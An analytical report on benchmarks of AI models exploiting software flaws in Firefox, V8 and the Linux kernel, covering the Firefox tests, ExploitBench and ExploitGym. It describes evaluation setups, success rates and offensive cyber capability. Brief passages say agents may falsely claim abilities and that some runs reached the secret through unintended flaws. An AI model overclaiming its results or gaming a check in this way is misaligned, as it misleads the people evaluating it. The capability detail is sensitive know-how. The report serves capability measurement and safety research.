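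This is an interpretation, because none of these tests varied the length of an attack or the feedback while keeping everything else the same, but it fits OpenAI's judgement in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. Browsers and operating systems are a stricter test because attacks on them usually require more steps. If the interpretation is right, models should trigger flaws in that software much more often than they exploit them.

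## Two Claude models on the same Firefox flaws

Anthropic's work on Firefox, one of the most thoroughly tested open-source programs, made the gap between finding and exploiting flaws widely known. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the browser but produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In April, Anthropic reported 181 working exploits from a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. Exploiting had improved a great deal, but nearly all of the 181 exploits relied on the same two flaws, so comparing the two totals overstates the improvement.

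### What Opus 4.6 found and exploited

Anthropic first asked Claude Opus 4.6 to reproduce old Firefox flaws. The model reproduced a high percentage of them, but it might have seen some in training, so Anthropic had it search the current version of Firefox for new ones. The search started with the JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages, and grew to cover nearly 6,000 files. Opus 4.6 reported its first flaw after 20 minutes.

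Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports, and according to Carlini and colleagues, every one described a real bug. Mozilla counted 22 as security flaws and rated 14 of those high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) describes the other 90 or so as bugs such as crashes and logic errors.

Anthropic then gave Opus 4.6 the flaws it had reported and asked it to exploit them. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), who studied one of the resulting exploits for Anthropic, counted about 350 attempts, with varied hints about where to look. Two attempts succeeded. The experiment cost about $4,000, or $2,000 per exploit, and Anthropic estimated that finding a flaw cost roughly a tenth as much as exploiting one. Five other Claude models produced no exploits.

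Anthropic concluded in March that Opus 4.6 was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them", which gave defenders the advantage. It also warned that the gap was unlikely to last very long. It published the results for Mythos Preview a month later.

### How the formal test worked

Once Mozilla had fixed the flaws, Anthropic turned the experiment into a formal test, described in its system card for Mythos Preview. Each model received crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, sorted into 50 categories. It worked on a standalone copy of the JavaScript engine, set up to resemble the process in which Firefox runs a web page.

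The instructions named one category as a starting point, but the model could move on to others. It also had to work out which crashes were worth pursuing. Anthropic ran each model five times per category, or 250 times in total.

For full marks, the model had to read a secret file and copy it to another folder, which it could do only by running code that the JavaScript engine should not allow. A crash that the model could partly control earned half marks. The test left out the browser's sandbox and its other layers of defence.

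### Comparing 2 with 181

Mythos Preview completed an exploit in 181 of its 250 runs, or 72.4%, and gained partial control in 29 more. Carlini and colleagues compared this with the original experiment, where Opus 4.6 used different hints and succeeded in two of about 350 attempts, or about 0.6%.

A fairer comparison uses Opus 4.6's score on the formal test. *Firefox 147*, a summary of the system card's charts, gives this as 0.8%, again two successes, but out of 250. Mythos Preview succeeded about 90 times as often. That ratio is very imprecise, because one more success for Opus 4.6 would have cut it to 60.

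The ratio also counts runs rather than flaws. Almost every successful run used the same two flaws, even when the instructions pointed the model to a different crash. When Anthropic repeated the test without those two flaws, the results were very different.

| Model | All flaws: partial or full control | All flaws: full exploit | Without the two flaws: partial or full control | Without the two flaws: full exploit |
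|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.4% | About 0% | 12.0% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 0.8% | 7.6% | About 0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84.0% | 72.4% | 85.2% | 4.4% |

Without the two flaws, Mythos Preview still gained at least partial control in most runs, but it rarely completed an exploit. Some of the remaining crashes may have been impossible to exploit, since the test had 50 categories and Mozilla had recognised only 22 security flaws in all of Opus 4.6's reports.

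Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could exploit four different flaws and Opus 4.6 only one. This difference is much smaller than 181 against 2, but it doesn't reflect how consistently Mythos Preview succeeded.

Most of the improvement was in reliability. At a success rate of 0.8%, 250 independent attempts have about an 87% chance of producing at least one exploit, so an attacker willing to pay for that many would probably have got one from Opus 4.6. With Mythos Preview, one or two attempts would usually have been enough.

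Choosing the right flaw mattered too. Sonnet 4.6 did better after Anthropic removed the two flaws. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suggested that Sonnet 4.6 had recognised those two as promising but could not use them to gain control, and had neglected the others.

A later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, nearly reached the maximum score. It completed 245 exploits in 250 runs, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Opus 5, according to Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1. If these models also relied on the two easiest flaws, their scores are weak evidence of whether they can exploit the others. Newer models may also have seen one exploit in training, because Ben Asher and colleagues published a detailed account of it in March 2026.

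### Why success was not a compromise of Firefox

Firefox runs each website in a separate sandboxed process, as Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains. An exploit like those in the test would give an attacker control of one such process, and the attacker would need at least one more exploit to escape it. Anthropic called Opus 4.6's exploits "crude" and said that Firefox's other defences would have stopped them.

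Mozilla also saw its defences stop AI models. Security researchers had escaped the sandbox in several similar ways, and Mozilla had responded by changing the browser's design instead of fixing each flaw separately. Mozilla later found in its logs that models had tried the same approach many times and failed because of that change.

Models did find other ways out of the sandbox, but in those searches Mozilla allowed attacks that began with the sandboxed process already under an attacker's control. The results therefore cover the second half of an attack, while Anthropic's test covered the first.

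There is some evidence that Mythos Preview could do both. Carlini and colleagues report that it once combined four flaws in a web browser and escaped two layers of sandboxing, but one example does not give a success rate. Outside testers gave an early copy of the model a properly configured, fully updated sandbox, and it found no new exploits.

### Did finding improve as much?

Mozilla used an early version of Mythos Preview to search Firefox for new flaws, and fixed 271 of them in Firefox 150, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. That is about 12 times the 22 flaws found with Opus 4.6, but the searches differed in much more than the model.

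Anthropic's researchers carried out the first search in two weeks. For the second, Mozilla built its own harness on top of its existing testing tools, ran many copies of the model in parallel, and refined the system with the engineers who handled the reports. More than 100 people contributed code to the wider effort. The second search also covered a newer version of the browser, from which Mozilla had already removed many flaws.

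Mozilla used Opus 4.6 in its own harness to find many more flaws than the original 22, including ways to escape the sandbox. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026) mentions dozens of further flaws that its team found after Anthropic's first batch.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws (66%) high severity, about the same proportion as for the original 22 (64%). It bases these ratings largely on the kind of crash a flaw causes and generally doesn't build exploits to check. The 271 flaws therefore can't be compared with an exploit rate in the way the original 22 roughly can.

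Another of Anthropic's tests is a better comparison, because each model had the same number of runs. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on each of about 7,000 places where outside data enters a program, across roughly a thousand open-source projects. They graded the worst crash from each run on five levels of severity. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused 150 to 175 crashes at the lowest level, about 100 at the next and one at the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the lowest two levels and took full control of 10 programs, which neither older model had done.

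The number of mild crashes roughly doubled, while the number of programs under full control rose from zero to 10. Exploiting flaws improved more sharply than finding them, but the gap remained large because Mythos Preview took full control in fewer than 2% of the cases where it caused a crash.

Newer Claude models differ mainly in how well they exploit flaws. On a smaller version of this test, Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 each triggered a flaw in about 80% of runs. Opus 5 gained full control 4 times, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 17 for Mythos 5.1.

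Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reached a similar conclusion from public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about 15 hacking tests, most of which measure exploitation, and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It could not tell how much the ability to find flaws had improved, because spending on searches had risen sharply at the same time.

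### The limited release

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. It gave access to selected companies and open-source developers through Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software. Carlini and colleagues used the Firefox result as their first example of how much the model had improved on Opus 4.6. They expected AI to help defenders most in the long run, but feared that attackers could benefit first if developers released such models carelessly. They also reported that Anthropic engineers without security training asked Mythos Preview to find and exploit a flaw overnight, and had a working exploit by morning.

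*Overview*, another summary of the system card, points out that Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* did not require the restriction. But in March, Anthropic had written that it would need to consider further safeguards if a model broke through the "exploitation barrier". Exploitation had become an informal threshold, although Anthropic had not said in advance what score would cross it.

In its monitoring system for Mythos Preview, Anthropic put exploit development in a higher-risk category than finding flaws. It did not block either for its vetted partners, but it planned to block most exploit development in models for the general public.

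In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which passes hacking requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to its system card. The rules for Fable 5.1 let anyone use it to find flaws in source code and write triggers for them, but its safeguards aim to stop it from writing exploits.

### Were the claims overstated?

People were already arguing over whether the limited release reflected a real danger or was a way to build hype by the time Mozilla announced the 271 fixes, according to Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026). flyingpenguin's blog post *The Boy That Cried Mythos* objects that Anthropic's test did not use the full Firefox browser and that Mythos Preview had not found the flaws. Both points are correct, and Anthropic disclosed them. They are good reasons not to describe the result as 181 successful attacks on Firefox. But supplying the flaws is a sensible way to measure exploitation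 separately from finding, and Opus 4.6 had the same advantages.

Doubts about finding flaws are stronger. Epoch AI cites the security start-up AISLE, which says small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because recognising a flaw in code that someone has already picked out is easier than finding it in a whole program.

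The case of curl is harder to dismiss. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in this widely used and heavily checked data-transfer program and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier AI tools. But those tools had already searched the code, so there may have been little left to find.

Some critics also pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several hacking tests and that its release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI found that some of these comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models were close to the maximum score. On harder tests, the version Anthropic gave its partners was clearly better at exploitation.

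Carlini and colleagues reported exploits for every major operating system and browser, but they also described serious flaws that Mythos Preview found and could not exploit. Supporters of the limited release sometimes went further than this evidence. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, wrote that general access would have given attackers exploits for essentially all software. Epoch AI took the more cautious view that wide access would probably force developers to fix flaws much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks.

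## ExploitBench: how far models get after triggering a flaw

Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes against Firefox used the same two flaws, so that test could not show how many different flaws the model could exploit. ExploitBench, which Lee and Brumley published in May 2026, gives the agent one flaw per run and records how far it gets on a scale that ends with the agent running code of its own choosing. Mythos Preview reached the top of the scale on 18 of 41 flaws. The eight publicly available models in the study each triggered between 5 and 27 of the flaws, but none reached the top in the main comparison.

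### The target and the task

All 41 flaws are in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly (a compact format for compiled programs) in Chrome, Edge and many other applications. V8's developers had already fixed them. Exploiting V8 is hard enough that Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for a V8 flaw, even if the flaw is already public.

The agent received V8's source code from just before the fix, the patch, and a short description of the flaw, but no input that triggered it. It could freely rebuild and debug its own copy of V8, while the graders ran its submissions on an untouched copy. It could submit as many times as it wanted, and once it demonstrated an ability, it kept the credit for the rest of the run. Each model had three runs per flaw, of up to 300 turns each. Lee and Brumley's headline figures include everything a model achieved in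 any of the three.

V8's standard defences stayed on. The most important is the V8 sandbox, which walls off the memory where a web page's objects live, so that a flaw in the engine does not expose the rest of the program's memory. Browsers also run each page inside a separate process sandbox, like the one in Firefox, but ExploitBench does not test this second sandbox. Cheng and colleagues compare a complete success to taking over one browser tab.

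### Five tiers

The 16 abilities fall into five tiers, which Lee and Brumley number downwards, so tier 1 is the hardest.

| Tier | What the agent has achieved | Abilities checked |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Made V8 run the flawed code | 2 |
| 4 | Triggered the flaw | 3 |
| 3 | Gained control of memory inside the V8 sandbox | 4 |
| 2 | Learned where the program keeps things, or gained control of memory, outside the sandbox | 5 |
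| 1 | Took over what the program does next, or ran its own code | 2 |

Reaching tier 5 takes little more than reading the patch, which shows the flawed lines, and almost every model did it on almost every flaw. The step from tier 3 to tier 2 matters most for security, because it requires getting past a defence that V8's developers built to contain flaws they had missed.

### Measuring partial progress automatically

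An agent may report that it can read protected memory when it can't, so ExploitBench makes it prove each ability. For example, to test whether an agent can read protected memory, the grading software places a random secret there and gives credit only if the agent's submission returns it. To test whether a submission triggers the flaw, the software checks it against the flawed and repaired versions of V8, much as *CyberBinGym* does. No person or AI model judges the work, and the same submission under the same random settings always gets the same score.

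The software tests three times whether each submission gains control of memory or of the program. Memory is arranged differently each time, and the submission must succeed every time. This stops an agent from getting credit for a lucky guess. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that relied on a fixed memory location, and none earned credit for it. The rule also undercounts unreliable exploits. One that works 80% of the time would pass all three tests only about half the time, although the agent could submit it again.

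None of the eight public models produced a complete exploit in the main comparison, but Lee and Brumley's tiers show large differences between them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gained control inside the sandbox on 16 flaws, and Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on none.

Partial scores can also give a developer some warning before a model crosses a capability threshold. A developer that counts only complete exploits sees zeros until the first success, and by then the model may already need stronger safeguards.

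### Where each model stopped

The table below gives the number of flaws on which each model reached each stage without coaching. The percentage in brackets is that number divided by the number for the previous stage.

| Model | Reached the flawed code | Triggered the flaw | Control inside the sandbox | Access outside the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 (90%) | 35 (95%) | 21 (60%) | 18 (86%) |
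| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 (66%) | 13 (48%) | 2 (15%) | 0 (0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 (59%) | 12 (50%) | 0 (0%) | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 (13%) | 0 (0%) | 0 | 0 |

Haiku 4.5 rarely triggered a flaw and never got further. Opus 4.7 gained control inside the sandbox on half of the flaws it triggered, but never got past the sandbox. GPT-5.5 got past the sandbox on two flaws. On one of them it also took over what the program did next, but it did not run its own code.

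Mythos Preview also failed most often at the sandbox, which stopped it on 14 of the 35 flaws where it got that far. It finished the exploit on 18 of the 21 flaws where it got past the sandbox. The four percentages in its row multiply to its overall success rate of 44%, or 18 out of 41.

The trigger rate exceeds the exploit rate by 46 percentage points for Mythos Preview, 66 for GPT-5.5, 59 for Opus 4.7 and 12 for Haiku 4.5. Haiku's gap is small because it could trigger hardly any flaws. The gap can grow as a model gets better at triggering flaws and shrink again as it learns to exploit them, so a small gap doesn't by itself mean that a model is good at exploitation.

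These percentages compare counts of flaws, and they have two weaknesses. A model may have gained its abilities on a given flaw in different runs. ExploitBench also checks each ability separately, so a flaw could count at a higher tier without counting at a lower one. For instance, some flaws in V8's JavaScript optimiser make it produce incorrect code without an immediate crash, which the checks for triggering can miss.

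Using individual runs, Lee and Brumley put Mythos Preview's chance of getting from control inside the sandbox to access outside it at nearly 100%, but that figure covers only the 21 flaws on which it got outside at least once. Across all the flaws, they count 99 runs with control inside the sandbox and 41 with access outside it, or 41%, so the sandbox was a serious obstacle for Mythos Preview too.

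Among the other public models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped at the sandbox, as Opus 4.7 did. Three models from Chinese companies, GLM 5.1, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7, mostly stopped after triggering the flaw, though GLM 5.1 gained control inside the sandbox on three flaws.

The public models got furthest on a group of WebAssembly flaws, where the relevant code is fairly small and self-contained. They made little progress on flaws in the JavaScript optimiser, which require the agent to reason about several stages of processing and when each happens. Mythos Preview's 18 successes included six WebAssembly flaws, three related to the optimiser and nine from an older collection, so the kind of flaw seems to have mattered less once the model was strong enough.

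### Did the models just need more turns or better prompts?

A model can fail because it runs out of turns, gives up too early or has a poor harness. Lee and Brumley looked for evidence of all three.

Lee and Brumley conclude that the public models' reasoning held them back more than the 300-turn limit did. If 300 turns had been too few, most failed runs should have used all of them, but they ended with widely varying numbers of turns left. Mythos Preview also completed many exploits under the same limit.

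Lee and Brumley's evidence doesn't rule out a smaller effect from the 300-turn limit. In the runs where Mythos Preview got outside the sandbox, it took 206 turns on average, with a standard deviation of 67. That average leaves out any run that would have succeeded after turn 300. Lee and Brumley also say that each step takes roughly ten times as many turns as the last, which would make a somewhat larger budget nearly useless. But Mythos Preview's averages rose much more slowly: 63 turns to reach the flawed code, 139 to gain control inside the sandbox, and 206 to gain access outside it.

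The 300-turn limit did hold back a later model on newer flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5% on a fresh set of V8 flaws under that limit, and 11.5% at similar settings "when hitting fewer limits".

To see whether models were giving up or wasting effort, Lee and Brumley repeated the test with coaching. The harness sent a model messages when it had gone 50 turns without submitting anything, when it had used three-quarters of its turns, and whenever it stopped early. These messages were automatic and contained no help with the flaw itself, although The Decoder described them as human hints. For GPT-5.5, Lee and Brumley also tried OpenAI's coding harness, Codex, in place of theirs.

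| Model and set-up | Triggered the flaw | Control inside the sandbox | Access outside the sandbox | Ran its own code | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no coaching | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| GPT-5.5, coaching | 32 | 22 | 1 | 0 | $67 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 31 | 20 | 1 | 1 | $10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no coaching | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, coaching | 11 | 8 | 0 | 0 | $20 |
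| Mythos Preview, no coaching | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| Mythos Preview, coaching | 38 | 37 | 27 | 16 | $299 |

Coaching GPT-5.5 with a reminder to keep going helped it gain control inside the sandbox on nine more flaws, so its original score of 13 understated what it could do at that stage. But it still almost never escaped the sandbox.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with coaching. This may be weak evidence of how it responds to advice, because about three times as many of its runs with coaching ended early when Google's service failed. It also reached the flawed code for fewer flaws, 29 instead of 40, and a reminder to submit more often is unlikely to have caused that drop.

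With coaching, Mythos Preview got outside the sandbox on six more flaws but completed two fewer exploits. Cheng and colleagues report that it ran its own code on 21 flaws, counting results with and without coaching together. If that figure covers the same runs, the model succeeded on 13 flaws under both conditions, on five only without coaching and on three only with coaching. With so few runs per flaw, chance could easily produce differences of that size.

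GPT-5.5 produced its only complete exploit when run in Codex, its developer's harness, on a flaw where it had already shown every other ability without Codex. Each run in Codex cost about a fifth of the usual amount. An attacker could therefore afford more attempts, but one extra success is tiny compared with Mythos Preview's 18. Lee and Brumley tested only one model in its developer's harness, so they can't say whether Claude or Gemini models would have gained more from theirs.

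According to the paper, GPT-5.5 got past the sandbox on at most two flaws and completed one exploit. Two other accounts report better results. Brumley, writing for Bugcrowd, says that it got past the sandbox on about half of the flaws and completed two exploits. The Decoder, citing the public leaderboard, also reported two completed exploits. With coaching or Codex, GPT-5.5 did gain control *inside* the sandbox on about half of the flaws, so Brumley may have confused the two stages.

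Based on these comparisons, extra turns, reminders or a different harness probably wouldn't have brought GPT-5.5 close to Mythos Preview. The comparisons can't show how much reliability, feedback and planning each contribute to the gap, because a stronger model could cope better with problems in all three.

### How consistent were the models?

When a model gained control inside the sandbox at least once on a flaw, it typically did so in 60% to 80% of its runs on that flaw. Mythos Preview was more consistent, succeeding in 99 of a possible 105 runs.

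The model was less consistent at completing exploits. Across the 18 flaws it fully exploited, the median was two successes in three runs. If that was also the average, about 29% of all its runs ended in a complete exploit, compared with the 44% of flaws it exploited under best-of-three scoring. The 29% is a better guide to what would happen if someone left the model to work on one of these flaws unattended. Its 72% in the Firefox test came from a much easier setup, where it could choose its flaw and did not face a sandbox.

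Opus 4.7 never escaped the sandbox without coaching, and escaped on only one flaw with it. In the runs without coaching, it gained control inside the sandbox 24 times. If it had then had the same 41% chance of escaping as Mythos Preview, and the runs were independent, the probability of 24 failures would have been about 3 in a million. The runs were not really independent, since they covered only 12 flaws, and those flaws may have been unusually hard to take further. Even so, Opus 4.7 was probably much worse at this step than Mythos Preview. Its one success with coaching suggests that its success rate is low rather than zero. With a 10% chance per run, it would still have failed all 24 times about 8% of the time.

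### How far the results apply

Some of the supplied patches include a test that demonstrates part of the problem, so high scores for triggering flaws are weak evidence that a model could find them unaided. However, an attacker targeting people who have not yet updated their browsers could realistically have the patch too.

All 41 flaws are in one engine, V8, which many researchers have studied and written about. A model that has learned how V8 works might do worse on an operating system or on closed-source commercial software. It might do better on software with weaker defences, and Brumley expects that public models can already complete exploits on easier targets.

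Some of the flaws have public write-ups, so models may have seen parts of the answers in training. A memorised exploit that depended on fixed memory locations would fail ExploitBench's checks, but a model could still recall the general plan and work out the details. Lee and Brumley say that agents mostly seemed to draw on general techniques, as a human expert would, but they don't claim to have ruled out memorisation.

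Some evidence suggests that Mythos Preview did more than recall exploits from its training data. According to Brumley, it exploited one flaw that had no public exploit. On another, it carried out a plan that Lee had discussed privately with another expert and dismissed as too complex. Brumley rates the model as comparable to a well-trained exploitation specialist but below the best human experts. These two exploits suggest that copying alone probably doesn't explain all 18 successes, but they don't show how much training on public material raised the total. Because OpenAI was worried about exposure to old flaws, it built its own version of the test from more recent ones.

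ExploitBench also leaves out some difficulties of a real attack. Its agent knows exactly which version of V8 it is attacking and can practise on an identical copy. Real attackers may be unsure of the version, may get only one attempt, and, after gaining control, usually want to do something useful without being noticed. Lee and Brumley warn against reading their scores as the success rate of real attacks.

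The study was not entirely independent. Anthropic paid for the use of its models. Lee and Brumley say that Anthropic had no part in the measurements, but Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic say that the company ran the Claude models and sent Lee and Brumley the results and transcripts to verify. Brumley works at Bugcrowd, which sells AI developers software for training models in hacking. The automatic checks make it harder for such interests to affect the scores, and Lee and Brumley have published their code and the transcripts for the public models.

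### Later scores

Lee and Brumley expected public models to catch up, and OpenAI came close within six weeks. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (26 June 2026) describes the model as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as much text. OpenAI at first released the model only to selected partners. OpenAI used five runs per flaw and the May paper used three, so the comparison is not exact.

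Anthropic also used five runs per flaw, both with and without coaching, in its July system card for Claude Opus 5, for a total of 410 runs per model.

| Model | Share of abilities shown, with coaching | Complete exploits, with and without coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 78% | 132 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 99 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31% | 0 |

The middle column is calculated from three of a model's five runs on each flaw. It is the share of abilities the model showed in at least one of those three runs, averaged over all the flaws. These averages are not comparable with Mythos Preview's 44%, which counts only complete exploits. Opus 4.8, for example, earned 40% of the available credit but completed an exploit in about 0.5% of its runs. Opus 5 completed one in about 24% of its runs, and Mythos 5 in about 32%.

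GPT-6 Astra has since scored 100%, which suggests that all 41 flaws were exploitable and that the failures in May were due to the models' limits and the test conditions.

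## ExploitGym: 898 known flaws and a time limit

ExploitGym, the test by Wang and colleagues that supplies a trigger for each flaw, covers 898 flaws in several kinds of software, compared with ExploitBench's 41 in one browser engine. However, it gives no credit for partial progress. In its main run, with defences off and two hours per flaw, Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws (17%) and GPT-5.5 exploited 120 (13%). The other five models each exploited 54 or fewer. With six hours per flaw, Mythos Preview exploited 204.

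### What the agent had to do

Of the 898 flaws, 520 are in ordinary programs such as video and encryption software, 185 are in V8 and 193 are in the Linux kernel. Developers had already fixed all of them. Many come from automated testing systems that feed programs huge numbers of unusual inputs and record the crashes. Others come from human reports and a Google programme that collects working kernel exploits.

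The agent received the source code, a description of the flaw, a trigger and a copy of the program to practise on, but not the patch, which Lee and Brumley had supplied in ExploitBench. It then had to attack a separate copy and capture a secret that it could reach only by running code the security rules forbade. Within the time limit, it could reset the target and attack as often as it liked.

An AI judge then read the record of the run and decided whether the attack had relied on the intended flaw. Wang and colleagues checked two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, against human experts on 58 runs. GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts every time. Opus 4.6 agreed on 56 and wrongly accepted two attacks that had used a different flaw.

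Both judges scored most of the successful runs, and people settled any disagreements. But Opus 4.6 was the only judge for Anthropic's runs, which tested Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 itself. The experts had rejected 28 of the 58 runs, and Opus 4.6 wrongly accepted 2 of those 28. At that rate, about 5 of Mythos Preview's 157 successes should not have counted.

Each model had one attempt per flaw, usually in its developer's own harness. Wang and colleagues say Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions, but Cheng and colleagues say all the models had identical prompts.

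### Results by type of software

The last three columns of the table divide each model's successes by type of software.

| Model | Captured the secret | Exploited the intended flaw | Ordinary programs (of 520) | V8 (of 185) | Linux kernel (of 193) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 107 | 38 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 71 | 27 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 38 | 15 | 1 |
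| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The best models exploited about the same share of flaws in V8 as in ordinary programs, although Wang and colleagues describe V8 as substantially harder. Mythos Preview exploited about 21% of the flaws in each group, and both GPT models did slightly better on V8. The models had fewer successes on V8 mainly because the test has fewer V8 flaws.

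The kernel was harder for most models. Other processes keep changing the memory that an attacker needs to predict, and some kernel flaws depend on timing that the attacker can't fully control. GPT-5.5 did best here, with nearly twice as many successes as Mythos Preview.

ExploitGym doesn't measure how well models find flaws, but most of its flaws in ordinary programs come from CyberGym, an earlier test by some of the same researchers. In CyberGym, the agent receives a description of a flaw and has to write a trigger for it. Opus 4.6 scored 74% on CyberGym, according to Epoch AI, but exploited only 2% of ExploitGym's flaws in ordinary programs. GPT-5.5 scored 82%, according to Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*, and exploited 14%.

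This comparison is rough. The two tests use different selections of flaws, and many of ExploitGym's may be impossible to exploit. But even if only 65% of its flaws in ordinary programs were exploitable, Opus 4.6 would have exploited fewer than 4% of those. CyberGym scores may also understate how well models can write triggers. A crash doesn't count if it also happens in the repaired program, and Epoch AI suspects that the instructions don't make clear that the agent must use the described flaw. Opus 4.6 was good enough at writing triggers that Wang and colleagues used it to produce some that were missing when they built ExploitGym.

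AI models are quickly getting better at exploiting flaws. GPT-5.5 exploited more than twice as many as a version of GPT-5.4 dated seven weeks earlier. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the Berkeley group that led the project, concludes that the gap between finding and exploiting flaws is closing fast. ExploitGym shows that exploitation is improving, but showing how the gap is changing would also require each model's rate of finding flaws.

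### Why the newer Opus did worse

Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 7 flaws, while the older Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Wang and colleagues found in the run records that Opus 4.7 often stopped early because it had judged the flaw unexploitable. Its runs averaged 14 minutes and 54 model calls, compared with 67 minutes and 286 calls for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7's successful runs averaged 22 minutes, so it typically stopped in less time than it needed to succeed.

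Some of its judgements must have been right, since some of the flaws probably can't be exploited. The test scores a correct judgement that a flaw can't be exploited as a failure, the same as a missed exploit. But a flaw can look harmless and still be exploitable. In one V8 task, the trigger crashed a debugging version of the engine but did no visible damage to the released version. GPT-5.4 still turned it into a complete exploit in 71 minutes, for about $16.

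The result doesn't show that Opus 4.7 was less skilled than Opus 4.6. Wang and colleagues ran Opus 4.7 below its maximum reasoning setting because, they say, it tended to stop early, but they ran Opus 4.6 at the maximum. The counts are also small. If each of the 22 successes were equally likely to come from either model, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 7 would occur about 13% of the time.

The difference in captured secrets, 36 to 9, is much less likely to be due to chance. Opus 4.6 captured 21 of its 36 secrets through flaws other than the intended one, and an agent that gives up after 15 minutes is unlikely to come across many of those.

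Opus 4.7 saved money by stopping early. Including failed runs, each of its successes cost about $440, compared with about $1,300 for Opus 4.6. An attacker with plenty of flaws to choose from might therefore prefer a model that stops early, although GPT-5.5 was cheaper than either, at about $260 per success.

### Refusals

A model can also fail because it refuses to try. Wang and colleagues ran the main test under programmes that switch off the developers' safety filters for approved researchers, but models can still refuse because of their training. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 refused 23. If GPT-5.4 had succeeded on those 36 tasks as often as on the rest, it would have gained only about two more exploits, so refusals hardly explain its score.

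When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's standard filters back on, GPT-5.5 exploited nothing. The filters blocked 88% of runs before the agent used any tools, and in the rest the agent never got beyond gathering information. This test used the default instructions, so it doesn't show how well the filters would stop someone trying to evade them.

### Two hours and six hours

The two-hour limit cut off 36% of GPT-5.5's runs and 24% of Mythos Preview's. Wang and colleagues reran Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 with six hours per flaw to see what more time would do.

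Opus 4.6's number of successes levelled off within 30 minutes. According to a chart by Wang and colleagues, it had 15 after two hours and 16 after six. Mythos Preview had 127 after two hours and 204 after six, and its total was still rising.

Wang and colleagues conclude that Opus 4.6 could not sustain the reasoning that harder flaws require. Tripling the time limit brought only one more exploit, so time was clearly not its main problem. The small gain also suggests that a more persistent Opus 4.7 would have ended up closer to Opus 4.6 than to Mythos Preview.

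Wang and colleagues take Mythos Preview's continued progress as evidence that it can sustain long, connected work. That is plausible, because a model that lost track of its task after an hour would have gained little from the next five. However, the curve shows only when each exploit was finished. The total would keep rising whether Mythos Preview built some exploits gradually over several hours or made many short attempts until one happened to work.

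Comparing one six-hour run with three fresh two-hour runs on the same flaw could separate these explanations. If the single long run succeeded more often, the model was probably building on its earlier work. Wang and colleagues don't report this comparison.

The paper also doesn't explain why Mythos Preview had only 127 successes at the two-hour mark of the long run, when it had 157 in the main test. A difference of 30 is rather large for chance alone. The model may have worked differently if it knew it had more time. The benefit of the longer limit is therefore uncertain, because the long run's final 204 successes are 61% more than 127 but only 30% more than 157.

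A time limit can also change how models compare. Zvi writes in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5, a later Anthropic model, started strongly on a two-hour budget but fell behind Mythos 5 at six hours.

Even with six hours, Mythos Preview failed to exploit 35 of the 239 flaws that models exploited across all the runs. In the two-hour test, GPT-5.5 exploited 29 flaws that Mythos Preview did not. An attacker with access to both models would have had exploits for 186 flaws, compared with 157 from Mythos Preview alone.

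### Exploits that used a different flaw

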